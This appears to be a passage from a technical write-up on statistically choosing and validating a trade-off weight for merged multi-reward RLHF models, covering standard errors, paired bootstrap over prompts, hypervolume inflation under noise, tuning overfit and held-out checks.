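A minimum average score does not protect every user. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the usual multiplier methods because their guarantees hold only on average, but its own fixed penalty also limits expected harm, not the harm in each answer. A developer who cannot accept rare, very harmful answers could instead cap the share of answers scoring below −12 and discard every candidate that exceeds the cap before comparing the rest.

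## How many validation prompts the comparison needs

The calculations so far treat each model's average scores as exact. But a developer estimates them from n validation prompts, and a different set of prompts would give slightly different fronts and perhaps a different β. The number of prompts needed depends on how far apart the candidates are, and using more prompts does not remove the randomness of training.

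### The error in a difference between two candidates

If a model's scores on individual prompts have standard deviation σ, their mean over n prompts has standard error σ/√n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger population, which suits a developer who cares about future users' prompts. A reward that is 0 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest has σ = 0.5, so the standard error of its mean is 0.050 with 100 prompts and 0.022 with 500.

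Choosing between candidates depends on the error of the difference between their means. When both models answer the same prompts, part of the error cancels, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the difference on one prompt has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ². The standard error of the average difference is therefore

σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n).

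If each model's scores have a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 across prompts, and the two models' scores on the same prompts have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their means is 0.050 for 100 prompts and 0.022 for 500, the same as for a single mean. Using different prompts for each model would raise it to 0.071 and 0.032. With ρ = 0.9, 100 shared prompts give the same standard error as 500 with ρ = 0.5. Developers can compute ρ from the saved scores.

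The table uses σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. Its last column gives the true gap that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Prompts | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking two models correctly, true gap 0.02 | Same, true gap 0.05 | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.063 | 63% | 79% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 66% | 84% | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 81% | 99% | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 96% | over 99% | 0.03 |

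Picking the better model takes far fewer prompts than showing that it is better. With a true gap of 0.05, 100 prompts are enough to pick the better model 84% of the time, but detecting the gap reliably takes nearly 800. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a similar calculation for answers marked right or wrong. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters here because even three candidates give three pairs to test.

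Sampling several answers to each prompt can also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of noise, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of prompts. Sampling more answers to the same prompts reduces only the first. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong answers and prompts of evenly spread difficulty, a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance of a model's mean by a third, and further answers can never bring the total reduction above two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts instead takes the same number of answers as sampling each prompt twice, and it halves the variance.

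Sampling extra answers to each prompt helps more when the candidates are similar. If the same prompts are hard for both models, pairing the scores by prompt removes most of the noise from the choice of prompts, and most of the remaining noise comes from the sampled answers. A second answer to each prompt then reduces the error almost as much as doubling the number of prompts.

Lowering the sampling temperature to make answers less random is a poor substitute for resampling, because it changes the model under test. Miller also shows that it can increase the variation between prompts. In a true-or-false example, always taking the likelier answer gives three times the smallest variance that resampling could reach.

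All these formulas assume independent prompts. Several questions about one passage, or several versions of one request, provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

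### From scores to hypervolume

A two-reward front with eleven models has 22 estimated mean scores, and an error in any of them can affect the hypervolume. Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, the error in the hypervolume is at most the sum of the absolute errors in these means. They study policies evaluated from logged data, but the bound holds whatever the source of the errors.

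This limit is too loose for a front of eleven models. If each of the 22 means is off by at most 0.05, the sum is 22 × 0.05 = 1.1, more than the area of the whole unit square. Errors in neighbouring models affect overlapping areas, so they cannot all count in full.

A tighter limit for two rewards follows from the reference-point formula. Raising every score by c has the same effect as lowering the reference point by c on both rewards. It increases the hypervolume by

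c(g₁ + g₂) + c²,

where g₁ and g₂ are the front's best gains over the reference point on the two rewards. No combination of errors of at most c can increase it more. Within the unit square this is never more than 2c, so errors of up to 0.05 change the hypervolume by at most 0.10. To be 95% confident that all 22 means stay within c, the developer should set c at about three standard errors. With σ = 0.5 and 500 prompts, c is then 0.07 and the limit on the hypervolume error is about 0.13.

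If every candidate's measured hypervolume is within e of its true value, the candidate with the highest measured hypervolume has a true hypervolume at most 2e below the best candidate's. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal candidates loses little hypervolume, however likely that mistake is.

Alizadeh and colleagues also analyse a more cautious rule, which subtracts each score's error margin before computing hypervolume. Its guarantee depends only on how accurately the best set of models is measured, whereas the ordinary rule can choose a bad set because one unreliable score makes it look excellent. The cautious rule makes little difference when all candidates have similar margins, as they usually do when scored on the same prompts. It matters more if one candidate has answered fewer prompts or has much more variable scores.

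### Noise makes a front look larger

Errors in the scores also push hypervolume upwards on average. Suppose two models both have true scores of (0.5, 0.5), so that with the reference point at (0, 0) their joint hypervolume is 0.25. Each measured score is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, independently of the others. Each model alone still covers 0.25 on average. The overlap between their boxes is the smaller first score times the smaller second score, and each of these minimums averages 0.45. The expected joint hypervolume is therefore

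0.25 + 0.25 − 0.45² = 0.2975,

or 19% too high.

If errors on the two rewards are independent, the hypervolume estimated from the validation prompts is, on average, at least the true value. This is because at each level of the second reward, hypervolume counts only the model with the highest first score among those that reach that level. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if each score is right on average.

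Shared errors reduce the inflation. If the errors in the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected hypervolume falls to 0.274, and if the errors are identical, it is exactly 0.25. Quadrupling the number of prompts, which halves independent errors to 0.05, also gives 0.274.

Inflation would not affect the choice of β if it were equal for all candidates, but it depends on how close together a front's models are. Two models at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) have a true hypervolume of 0.45. Errors of 0.1 cannot change which model is better on each reward, so the expected measured hypervolume is also 0.45. Two models that both have true scores of (0.65, 0.65) have a true hypervolume of 0.4225 but an expected measured hypervolume of 0.485. The worse front therefore scores higher on average, and repeating the comparison with equally noisy scores would not correct this.

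Branke shows the same problem with two other measures, where lower values are better. Raising the maximum noise added to the same set of solutions from 0.01 to 0.2 improved IGD⁺ from 6.4 to 4.2. It also improved R2, which averages the utility of the best solution for each of many users, from 12.7 to 7.1. Branke proposes versions in which simulated users choose by the noisy scores but receive the true ones. These versions correctly rated the noisier set as worse. Branke leaves a similar version of hypervolume for future work.

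In simulations, researchers can measure the inflation directly. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) computes hypervolume once from the noisy values and once after averaging 30 repeats of each solution. A language-model developer can do the same by sampling several answers to each prompt, but this corrects only for noise in the answers, because the prompts stay the same.

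Mean inner product avoids this inflation because it doesn't involve taking the highest of several scores, so positive and negative errors cancel on average. Its standard error is also simple to calculate. For each prompt, the developer averages the weighted reward over the eleven models and takes the difference between two candidates, then applies the standard error formula for a mean to these differences.

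### The winner's score is too high

Choosing the candidate with the highest measured hypervolume adds a further upward bias to the winning score. Suppose three candidates are equally good and their measured hypervolumes have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The winner's measured hypervolume is then too high by 0.85s on average. With ten candidates the excess is 1.54s, so trying more values of β makes the winning score less reliable. If the errors have correlation ρ, both figures are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because errors shared by all candidates don't affect which one wins.

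Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirm that the expected disappointment is smaller when the true values of the alternatives are further apart. Luck adds little to a clear winner's score, but it may account for most of the lead when a candidate barely beats several similar ones. Among three equal candidates, the winner leads the runner-up by 0.85s on average, so a lead of this size is not evidence of a real difference.

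### Spacing measures and adaptive searches

Some measures of a front are even more sensitive to noise than hypervolume. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their summarisation models on ten batches of 64 prompts. One of their measures was the gap ratio, the longest distance between neighbouring models on the front divided by the shortest. For their method it averaged 2.93, with a standard deviation of 5.35. The ratio cannot be below 1, so a single batch must have produced most of this spread. For example, nine batches with ratios near 1.2 and one near 18 would give these figures. Jiang and colleagues attribute the instability to the small batches, in which a few unusually short or long gaps can greatly change the ratio.

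Noise can also misdirect a search that uses measured hypervolume to choose which setting to try next. A common rule for such searches, expected hypervolume improvement, fits a statistical model to past measurements and tests the setting expected to add the most hypervolume. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, tested this rule on an artificial problem with noise equal to 5% of each objective's range. Some points looked Pareto optimal only by chance, and the search used its budget "trying to optimize noise" around them, which produced a clumped front with little variety.

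They found similar clumping when they replaced the measured values with the model's best estimates. Their own version draws many possible sets of true values, finds the front for each, and averages the expected improvement over them. On the same problem, it found a well-spread front. Averaging a reward between 0 and 1 with σ = 0.5 over 100 prompts gives the same 5% noise. Clumping could therefore occur if a developer tests β = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then uses the results to pick more values near the apparent winner. It does not arise if the developer stops after the first three.

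### Are the short-run leads in Bone Soups real?

In the short runs, the hypervolume for β = 0.6 was 6.0% higher than the runner-up's for factuality and relevance, 3.7% higher for completeness and relevance, and 2.7% higher for factuality and completeness. Xie and colleagues report no error bars for these hypervolumes.

The results from Jiang and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the error might be. Their method's hypervolume was 4.03 with a standard deviation of 0.35 between batches, compared with 3.76 and 0.31 for evenly spaced weights. One batch of 64 prompts therefore had an error of 8% to 9%. If the error shrinks with √n, it would be about 7% for 100 prompts and 3% for 500. If the errors of two fronts have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the difference between the fronts has the same error as one front.

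By this estimate, the leads in Bone Soups are 0.4 to 0.9 standard errors if Xie and colleagues used 100 prompts, and 0.9 to 2 if they used 500. Among three equally good candidates, chance alone would produce an average lead of about 4% with 100 prompts and 2% with 500. But Jiang and colleagues used a different task and reward models and their own reference point, all of which affect the percentage error.

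The completeness reward can be checked more directly because it gives each answer +1 or −1, so σ is 1 if half of the answers pass and 0.8 if 80% do. For completeness and relevance, β = 0.6 led by 0.027 on a hypervolume of 0.762. If the best gains on the two rewards are about equal, each is at least 0.87, so raising the completeness of every model on the runner-up's front by 0.03 would erase the lead. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 500 prompts, the completeness difference between two models has a standard error of 0.045. The error for the whole front is smaller because errors at different points partly cancel, but the lead could still easily be due to chance.

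The results are similar for mean inner product, where the leads of β = 0.6 were 0.030, 0.014 and 0.002. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the developer would need about 1,100 prompts for the first lead to equal two standard errors, about 5,100 for the second, and more than 100,000 for the third. A higher ρ would reduce these numbers, but the third would probably still be impractically large.

The best evidence that the leads are real is that β = 0.6 won for all three pairs of rewards. If the candidates were equally good and the errors independent, the same value would win all three by chance one time in nine. The evidence is mild at best, because the comparisons share reward models and probably prompts, so their errors may be related.

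To conclude that the leads are real, a reader would need to know how many prompts and answers Xie and colleagues used, how much the difference between candidates varies from prompt to prompt, and how much hypervolume varies between training runs. A reader could work out all of this except the variation between training runs from the saved scores for each prompt and the reference point.

### A paired bootstrap over prompts

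The bootstrap simulates drawing new validation sets by resampling the existing one. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple mean but useful for more complicated estimates, and hypervolume is one of these.

1. Save the score of every model on every prompt and reward. Three candidates with eleven preference weights and two rewards give 66 scores per prompt.
2. Draw n prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for all candidates. If several prompts belong to one passage or conversation, draw whole groups.
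3. Average the scores again, find each candidate's front from scratch, and compute its hypervolume from the original reference point.
4. Record the differences between the candidates' hypervolumes and which candidate won.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences between two candidates gives an approximate confidence interval.

Finding the front again in step 3 is essential because a model may be on the front only by luck. If the developer kept the original front, the interval would not account for this. Using the same draw for all candidates preserves the correlation between their scores, which narrows the interval for the difference. The procedure needs no new answers and takes little time.

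How often each candidate wins is also informative. If β = 0.6 wins 55% of the draws and β = 0.7 wins 40%, the prompts barely distinguish them, and the developer can reasonably choose on other grounds, such as controllability. These percentages are not the probabilities that each candidate is truly best, partly because the inflation from noise affects them too.

The bootstrap can estimate this inflation. Resampling adds more noise to the scores, so the average bootstrap hypervolume is usually higher than the measured one. Subtracting the difference from the measured hypervolume roughly corrects each candidate's value. The correction is least reliable when several models on a front are almost tied, which is also when the inflation is largest.

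Tsoi and Dönmez (2026, *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*) use paired bootstrap intervals on 700 response pairs to compare merged models with models trained directly for the same weights. In five of ten comparisons, the interval for the difference included zero, which they describe as no detected difference rather than as evidence that the models are equally good. The same applies to β, where an interval from −0.05 to 0.06 includes zero but also allows a difference that the developer would care about.

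### Variation between training runs

Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model with a single random seed and note that they therefore "cannot quantify seed variation". A bootstrap over prompts cannot measure it either, because it resamples scores from the same trained models. Jiang and colleagues trained one model for each weight, so their batch-to-batch errors also leave out seed variation.

Suppose a candidate's true score varies between training runs with standard deviation τ, and the developer averages m runs per candidate. The standard error of the difference between two candidates is then approximately

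√(2τ²/m + 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n).

If τ = 0.03, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error with one run per candidate is 0.066 for 100 prompts and 0.048 for 500. Adding more prompts can't bring it below 0.042. With three runs per candidate and 500 prompts, it falls to 0.033.

The real variation may be larger or smaller than this. Xie and colleagues used three seeds because PPO training is unstable, but they do not report how much each candidate's hypervolume varied, so their results give no value for τ. The variation may also differ between candidates, because merging at β = 0.6 magnifies training errors at the ends of the front.

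Unlike a lucky set of prompts, a lucky training run produces a model that really is better. Some of that advantage may last if the developer continues the winning short run, but if they start again with a new seed, only the part of the lead that came from β remains.

A developer can check the measurements by comparing two things that should not differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* tests its method on two samples of answers from the same model. Similarly, the developer can sample answers twice for one candidate's front to see how much its hypervolume changes through answer noise alone, then train that candidate again with another seed and repeat the comparison. If either change is as large as the difference in hypervolume between two values of β, the developer has no good reason to prefer the higher-scoring value. With two rewards, the second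 seed requires two more short runs, much less training than repeating all three candidates, but it shows the variation for only one value of β.

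## Checking the chosen weight on prompts not used to choose it

A bootstrap over the validation prompts shows how easily a different sample of prompts could have changed which weight was chosen, but it reuses the scores used to make that choice. To measure how good the chosen weight is, the developer needs prompts that were not used to choose it. With several rewards, the result can be hard to interpret because the Pareto front may also change.

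### How a front changes on new prompts

Every model's average scores shift a little from one set of prompts to another. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this can alter a front. Two models may swap order on the first reward between the validation and test sets. Or one model may come to dominate another on the test set, so that the dominated model drops off the front.

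According to the figures in the previous section, a test set of 500 prompts correctly orders two models with a true difference of 0.02 81% of the time. Suppose two neighbouring models on a front differ by 0.02 on each reward, in opposite directions, and the errors on the two rewards are independent. One model will then appear to dominate the other on about 31% of test sets, and the two will appear in the wrong order on both rewards on about 4%.

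Feurer and colleagues raise two objections to dropping the models that others dominate on the test set and computing the hypervolume of the rest. A user may already have picked one of the dropped models because of its validation scores, so the result overstates what users get. A method could also raise its score by returning as many models as possible, since any that others dominate on the test set would be dropped.

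They propose instead computing two fronts from the models on the validation front. The optimistic front contains the models that none of the others dominates on the test set. The pessimistic front contains the models that dominate none of the others there. The approximation gap is the difference between the two fronts' hypervolumes, and it is zero if no model dominates another on the test set. Here is an invented example with three models.

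| Model | Validation scores | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| Q | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| R | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.5) |

On the validation set, P, Q and R are all on the front, and their hypervolume with reference point (0, 0) is 0.45. On the test set, R dominates Q. The optimistic front is P and R, with a hypervolume of 0.49, and the pessimistic front is P and Q, with 0.32. An ordinary test hypervolume is the optimistic one, so it would appear to improve from 0.45 to 0.49, even though a user who chose Q for its 0.6 on the second reward gets 0.4 on the test set.

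The pessimistic front can also exaggerate the gap. If a fourth model scored (0.2, 0.2) on the test set, the other three would dominate it, and it would make up the whole pessimistic front, with a hypervolume of 0.04. A large gap is therefore a warning sign rather than a measure of how many users lose out. The mean inner product on the test prompts is a useful addition because it counts the model each user receives, whether or not another model dominates it.

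### The experiment on credit data

Feurer and colleagues looked for the gap in a small dataset of 1,000 German credit records, 30% of them in the positive class. They used 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The two objectives were precision, the share of records the model labels positive that are positive, and recall, the share of positive records that the model finds. They tried random settings for two kinds of model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a linear classifier.

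| Model | Trials | Validation hypervolume | Pessimistic test | Optimistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| | 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| | 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| | 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |
| Linear classifier | 50 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.599 |
| | 100 | 0.594 | 0.563 | 0.580 |
| | 200 | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| | 500 | 0.634 | 0.564 | 0.592 |

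Going from 200 to 500 trials raised the random forest's validation hypervolume from 0.643 to 0.656. Its pessimistic test hypervolume fell from 0.606 to 0.572 while its optimistic one rose, widening the gap between them from 0.021 to 0.066. It was therefore unclear whether the extra trials had made the forest better or worse. For the linear classifier, both test values fell.

The two values also allow a cautious comparison of methods, in which one counts as better if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule the linear classifier is better after 50 trials, the forest is better after 200, and neither is better after 500. Feurer and colleagues say that no conclusion is possible after 100 trials, but by their own numbers the forest is better there, at 0.597 to 0.580. Even after 200 trials, the forest's front does not dominate all of the linear models.

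These results come from one split of one dataset, which Feurer and colleagues chose partly because its small size makes performance vary. The test set has only about 60 positive records, so recall alone has a standard error of up to 0.06.

### From 500 trials to three weights

Choosing β is a much smaller search than the forest's. The forest's front contains the few models kept from up to 500 trials, and a lucky validation score helps a model get onto it. A developer comparing three values of β picks one of three fronts, and each front starts with eleven models determined by the preference weights rather than by their scores. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates and about 3.0 with 500. The large gap after 500 trials is therefore a poor guide to the gap with three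 values of β.

The changes within a front carry over, because they depend on how close neighbouring models are and not on the length of the search. They may matter little for choosing β, since neighbouring models cover mostly the same area, but they matter more to a user who moves the control one step and finds that both rewards get worse.

### How often tuning overfits

A chosen setting usually scores worse on the test set than on the validation set, but this does no harm if it is still the best choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, study the harmful case, in which a search gives up a better setting for one that only looks better on validation data. They follow the setting in the lead at each point of the search and define relative overtuning as

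(final test error − lowest test error) / (first test error − lowest test error),

where all three errors belong to settings that were in the lead at some point. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final choice has 17%. Relative overtuning is then 0.4, because the search lost two of the five percentage points it had gained. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first setting.

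Schneider and colleagues calculated this for seven published collections of tuning runs. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, 70% had a value below 0.1, and 10% had a value above 1. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved the test result by at least 0.001, because the ratio is unstable or undefined there. The excluded runs are also informative for a developer, since they show how often tuning barely improved the test result. The collections differed widely. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% ended up worse than they started.

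In one collection of 14,400 runs, each with 500 settings, the odds of overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits of the data, lowered the odds by about 38% compared with a single validation split. In the fitted model, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.4 over the first 380 settings and then fall slightly. The model was fitted to runs of 500 settings, so it is imprecise for the first three, but with three candidates a worse setting can replace a better one at most twice.

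Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how test accuracy changes when researchers choose settings on the data they use to report results. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with eight architectures per benchmark and 30 runs per architecture. In each run they split the data afresh, trained 30 models with random settings, and picked one model by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. The difference in their test accuracy is the advantage of choosing on the test set. It can't be negative, because both picks come from the same 30 models.

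| Benchmark | Average advantage (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

The ranges cover the eight architectures. When the advantage was zero, both rules nearly always picked the same model. The effect was statistically significant from about three settings on MNIST-1D and MRPC, and from about 13 on CIFAR-10. A developer comparing three values of β should therefore expect some inflation when reporting the score used to choose among them.

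The inflation hardly changed the ranking of architectures on these three benchmarks. Only two adjacent architectures swapped places, and they were 0.30 points apart, well within the variation between runs. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on test data is less harmful than textbooks suggest, as long as researchers tune every method the same way and say so. They used random search, and a search guided by its earlier results could overfit more.

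Equal treatment matters for Bone Soups because Xie and colleagues use validation data to choose both β and α, where α sets how far they push merged models away from the starting model. They list no separate validation split for question answering. The test set has 500 prompts, the same number as the dataset's development examples, so a reader cannot rule out that the validation prompts came from the test set.

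If they did, the effect on β was probably small. The test results favoured 0.7 and 0.8 for two of the three pairs of rewards, but the short runs still selected 0.6. Checking α the same way would require test results for all five values.

### A setting that held up

Tuning can also be stable. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tunes a coefficient that affects only how a finished model's answers compare with one another. In the simpler version, the model writes 16 answers to a question. The method scores each answer by its log-probability with and without the user's stated preference in the prompt, and the coefficient sets how much the preference counts. Another version applies the same score to parts of answers in a tree search.

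Zhang and colleagues compared coefficients of 3, 10, 20 and 50 for both versions on four tasks, using a validation split with 20% of the data. In seven of the eight cases, the validation split selected the coefficient they had used for their main results. In the eighth, it selected 20 instead of 50, which lowered the score on the remaining data from 17.1 to 16.9.

This is reassuring, but it is an easier test than choosing β. All four coefficients use the same model, so there is no variation between training runs, and each case has a single score instead of a front. The main results also seem to include the validation data, which makes agreement more likely. Zhang and colleagues do not report the other coefficients' scores on the remaining data, so it is unclear whether the selected value was the best there.

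The Bone Soups results look worse, since the selected β was best on the test set for only one of three reward pairs. However, Xie and colleagues changed both the prompts and the amount of training between selection and test. Scoring the fully trained models on the validation prompts as well would separate the two effects, and would require generating more answers but no more training.

### Prompts that differ from those in use

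A test set drawn from the same source as the validation set shares its biases. If real users ask different questions, a weight that scores well on both sets may be wrong for them.

*Evolutionary Soups*, which adjusts merging coefficients for each prompt, gives evidence that the best trade-off depends on the prompt. Merging models with many coefficients and picking the best result for each prompt raised the weighted reward by up to 13% on a safety dataset and up to 25% on summaries, compared with using the preference weights as coefficients. Some of that gain is luck, since the best of many answers would score higher even if all the coefficients were equally good. But the paper's explanation is plausible. An answer to a harmless question is already safe, so putting more weight on helpfulness reduces safety little, while a risky question needs more weight on harmlessness.

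The choice can therefore depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose candidate X has an average weighted reward of 0.70 on ordinary prompts and 0.50 on risky ones, while candidate Y averages 0.66 and 0.62. X is better if fewer than 25% of prompts are risky. Using a validation set from a safety dataset, with half of its prompts risky, would lead to choosing Y, although X would be better for a product in which 5% of prompts are risky.

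A developer who knows roughly what users ask can correct for this without generating new answers. They average each model's rewards within each type of prompt, then combine these averages in the proportions expected in use. They have to compute the front and its hypervolume from the combined averages. Averaging the hypervolumes of the separate types would give a different number, because hypervolume is not linear in the scores.

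Reweighting cannot help with types of prompt missing from the validation set. *Evolutionary Soups* gives a theoretical guarantee only for new prompts from the training distribution, and it advises developers to validate a selected model again before using it in a new domain.

### When the reward models also judge

In Bone Soups, the reward models that train the candidates also score them. If the factuality model mistakenly rewards answers that sound confident, training will make some candidates sound more confident than others, and those candidates will get higher factuality scores for it. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the same error recurs on all of them.

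The bias may vary with β. With a high β, each base model trains mostly on one reward and can gain more from that reward model's errors. With a low β, the other rewards can offset some of those errors, as Xie and colleagues suggest. Scoring with the same reward models could therefore favour a high β. But a low β relies more on extrapolation, which could amplify any errors the base models have learned.

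The risk is clearer for α, because setting α = 0.5 moves the merged model 1.5 times as far from the starting parameters after training has ended, when the KL penalty no longer guards against the reward model's errors. If the reward model's score keeps rising with α, the answers may be improving or they may be exploiting those errors, and the two cases cannot be distinguished using the same reward model.

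The GPT-4 comparison with Rewarded Soups does use a separate judge. It supports mixing rewards, but it doesn't bear on the choice of β, because Xie and colleagues did not compare different values of β. They also told GPT-4 to try to avoid equal scores, which can turn trivial differences into apparent preferences.

*Evolutionary Soups* also bases its main measures on the reward models used in training. It reports that a language model's judgements agreed closely with those reward models on one of three tasks. Like the work of Xie and colleagues, it does not include a full human evaluation.

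### Checks before adopting a weight

The developer sets aside separate test prompts before the short runs. After full training, models trained with the chosen weight and models trained with a default weight answer these prompts, and the developer compares their hypervolumes using the reference point and preference weights from the selection. Two fronts need 22 models instead of 33, so the same number of answers covers 50% more prompts. The developer should report the pessimistic hypervolume as well as the usual one. If the developer changes the weight because of the result, the final measurement needs new prompts.

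In ordinary machine learning, setting data aside for the final selection can make the results worse because it leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque, covering 118 datasets, that found this effect. The problem is smaller when choosing a trade-off weight, because a reward model can score answers without human labels, so extra prompts are often easy to add.

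A judge other than the reward models used to choose β should compare the leading values of β with each other, at the ends of the front as well as in the middle. This judge could be a reward model trained on other data, a language model or, best of all, people. It should be shown each pair of answers in both orders. With 200 independent pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a rate of 57% is moderately good evidence of a difference. If a candidate scores much better than the others under the original reward models but not under the other judge, the developer should check its answers for signs that it exploits those reward models before releasing it.

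**Fresh prompts for each round.** *Evolutionary Soups* searches over many generations of small networks that set the merging coefficients. It scores each generation on a new set of 1,024 prompts, so a network that was lucky once has to be lucky again to survive. The paper bounds the chance that an inferior network survives T generations through noise alone by ρᵀ, where

ρ = 2 exp(−2Dδ²)

for D prompts per generation, scores between 0 and 1, and a true shortfall of δ on some reward. With 1,024 prompts and δ = 0.05, ρ is about 0.012. With δ = 0.02 it is 0.88, and the bound is still 28% after ten generations.

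The bound is somewhat too favourable. The proof covers only errors of at least δ, but an inferior network could also survive if its own score were δ/2 too high and a competitor's δ/2 too low. Allowing for this takes about four times as many prompts. The prompts were also not always new, because the 30 generations on the safety dataset went through about 10,000 training prompts three times.

A developer choosing β can use the same idea on a small scale, with one set of prompts to reduce three candidates to two, another to choose between those two, and a third to select α. All candidates in a round should answer the same prompts to keep the benefit of pairing.

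The developer names a default weight before seeing any scores, such as the value from an earlier project, and replaces it only if the gain is clearly larger than its error and large enough to matter. This rule would have made a difference in the question-answering experiments if the default had been β = 0.7. In the short runs, 0.6 scored 4% to 8% higher than 0.7 for all three pairs of rewards. Switching to 0.6 every time would have raised the test hypervolume by 0.01 for two pairs and lowered it by 0.03 for completeness and relevance.

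If the developer had required a lead of two standard errors before switching, using the rough estimates from the previous section, they would have kept the default for every pair with 100 validation prompts. With 500, they would have switched for factuality and completeness, gaining 0.01, and kept 0.7 for completeness and relevance, avoiding the loss of 0.03. The lead for factuality and relevance would have been almost exactly at the threshold.

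## Other ways to set or avoid the trade-off weight

The search over β compares a few values once, on one validation set, and fixes the best one before full training. Other methods change the weights during training, space them according to the shape of the front, or train a single model that follows whatever weights a user specifies. Several need no validation set or reference point.

### Adjusting the rewards during training

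Lu and colleagues use hypervolume throughout training. The developer first sets ordinary preference weights, such as 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 each for conciseness and clarity. After every training step, the model answers the validation prompts, and the algorithm calculates how much hypervolume its average scores add to a buffer of earlier results. If the increase is ΔHV, the algorithm multiplies every reward in the next step by

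0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV).

The factor is 0.5 when a step adds nothing to the hypervolume, 0.65 when it adds 0.1 and 1.64 when it adds 1. The developer still needs a reference point. Unlike a ranking by hypervolume, the factor also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying one reward by ten makes every ΔHV ten times as large.

All the rewards are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as the developer set it and only the strength of each training step changes. With GRPO, one of the three reinforcement learning algorithms in the experiments, even the step strength should stay the same. Standard GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, so a factor common to all of them cancels.

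Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three sets of preference weights. The table shows how adding the factor changed accuracy, response length in tokens (lower is better) and clarity. Each result is an average over a run's non-dominated checkpoints, so a developer would still have to pick one.

| Algorithm | Accuracy-focused weights | Equal weights | Efficiency-focused weights |
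|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.018, −82, +0.008 | −0.007, −4, +0.020 | +0.003, +81, −0.003 |
| REINFORCE | +0.016, −10, +0.011 | −0.010, −35, −0.016 | +0.012, −58, +0.015 |
| RLOO | +0.002, +136, −0.025 | +0.003, −81, +0.015 | +0.013, +135, +0.013 |

All three measures improved in four of the nine cases, and at least one got worse in the other five. The largest gain in accuracy came with GRPO, where the factor should cancel, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The factor didn't make training much faster either. On average, the models reached their fronts 2.5 steps sooner with GRPO and 1 to 2 steps later with the other two algorithms.

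This method uses the validation set after every step and feeds the result back into training, whereas the search over β uses it only once. A set of scores that is high by chance can enter the buffer and make later, real gains look smaller. Each step passes back only one number, which limits how closely the model can fit the validation prompts, but scores on those prompts are no longer a fair measure of the final model.

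Another method from the same paper needs neither validation prompts nor a reference point. It changes the weights themselves, using the gradient gᵢ of each objective. At every step, the algorithm multiplies weight i by

exp(c gᵢ · Σⱼ gⱼ),

where c sets the speed of the change, and rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. In one run, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which the model was slower to learn.

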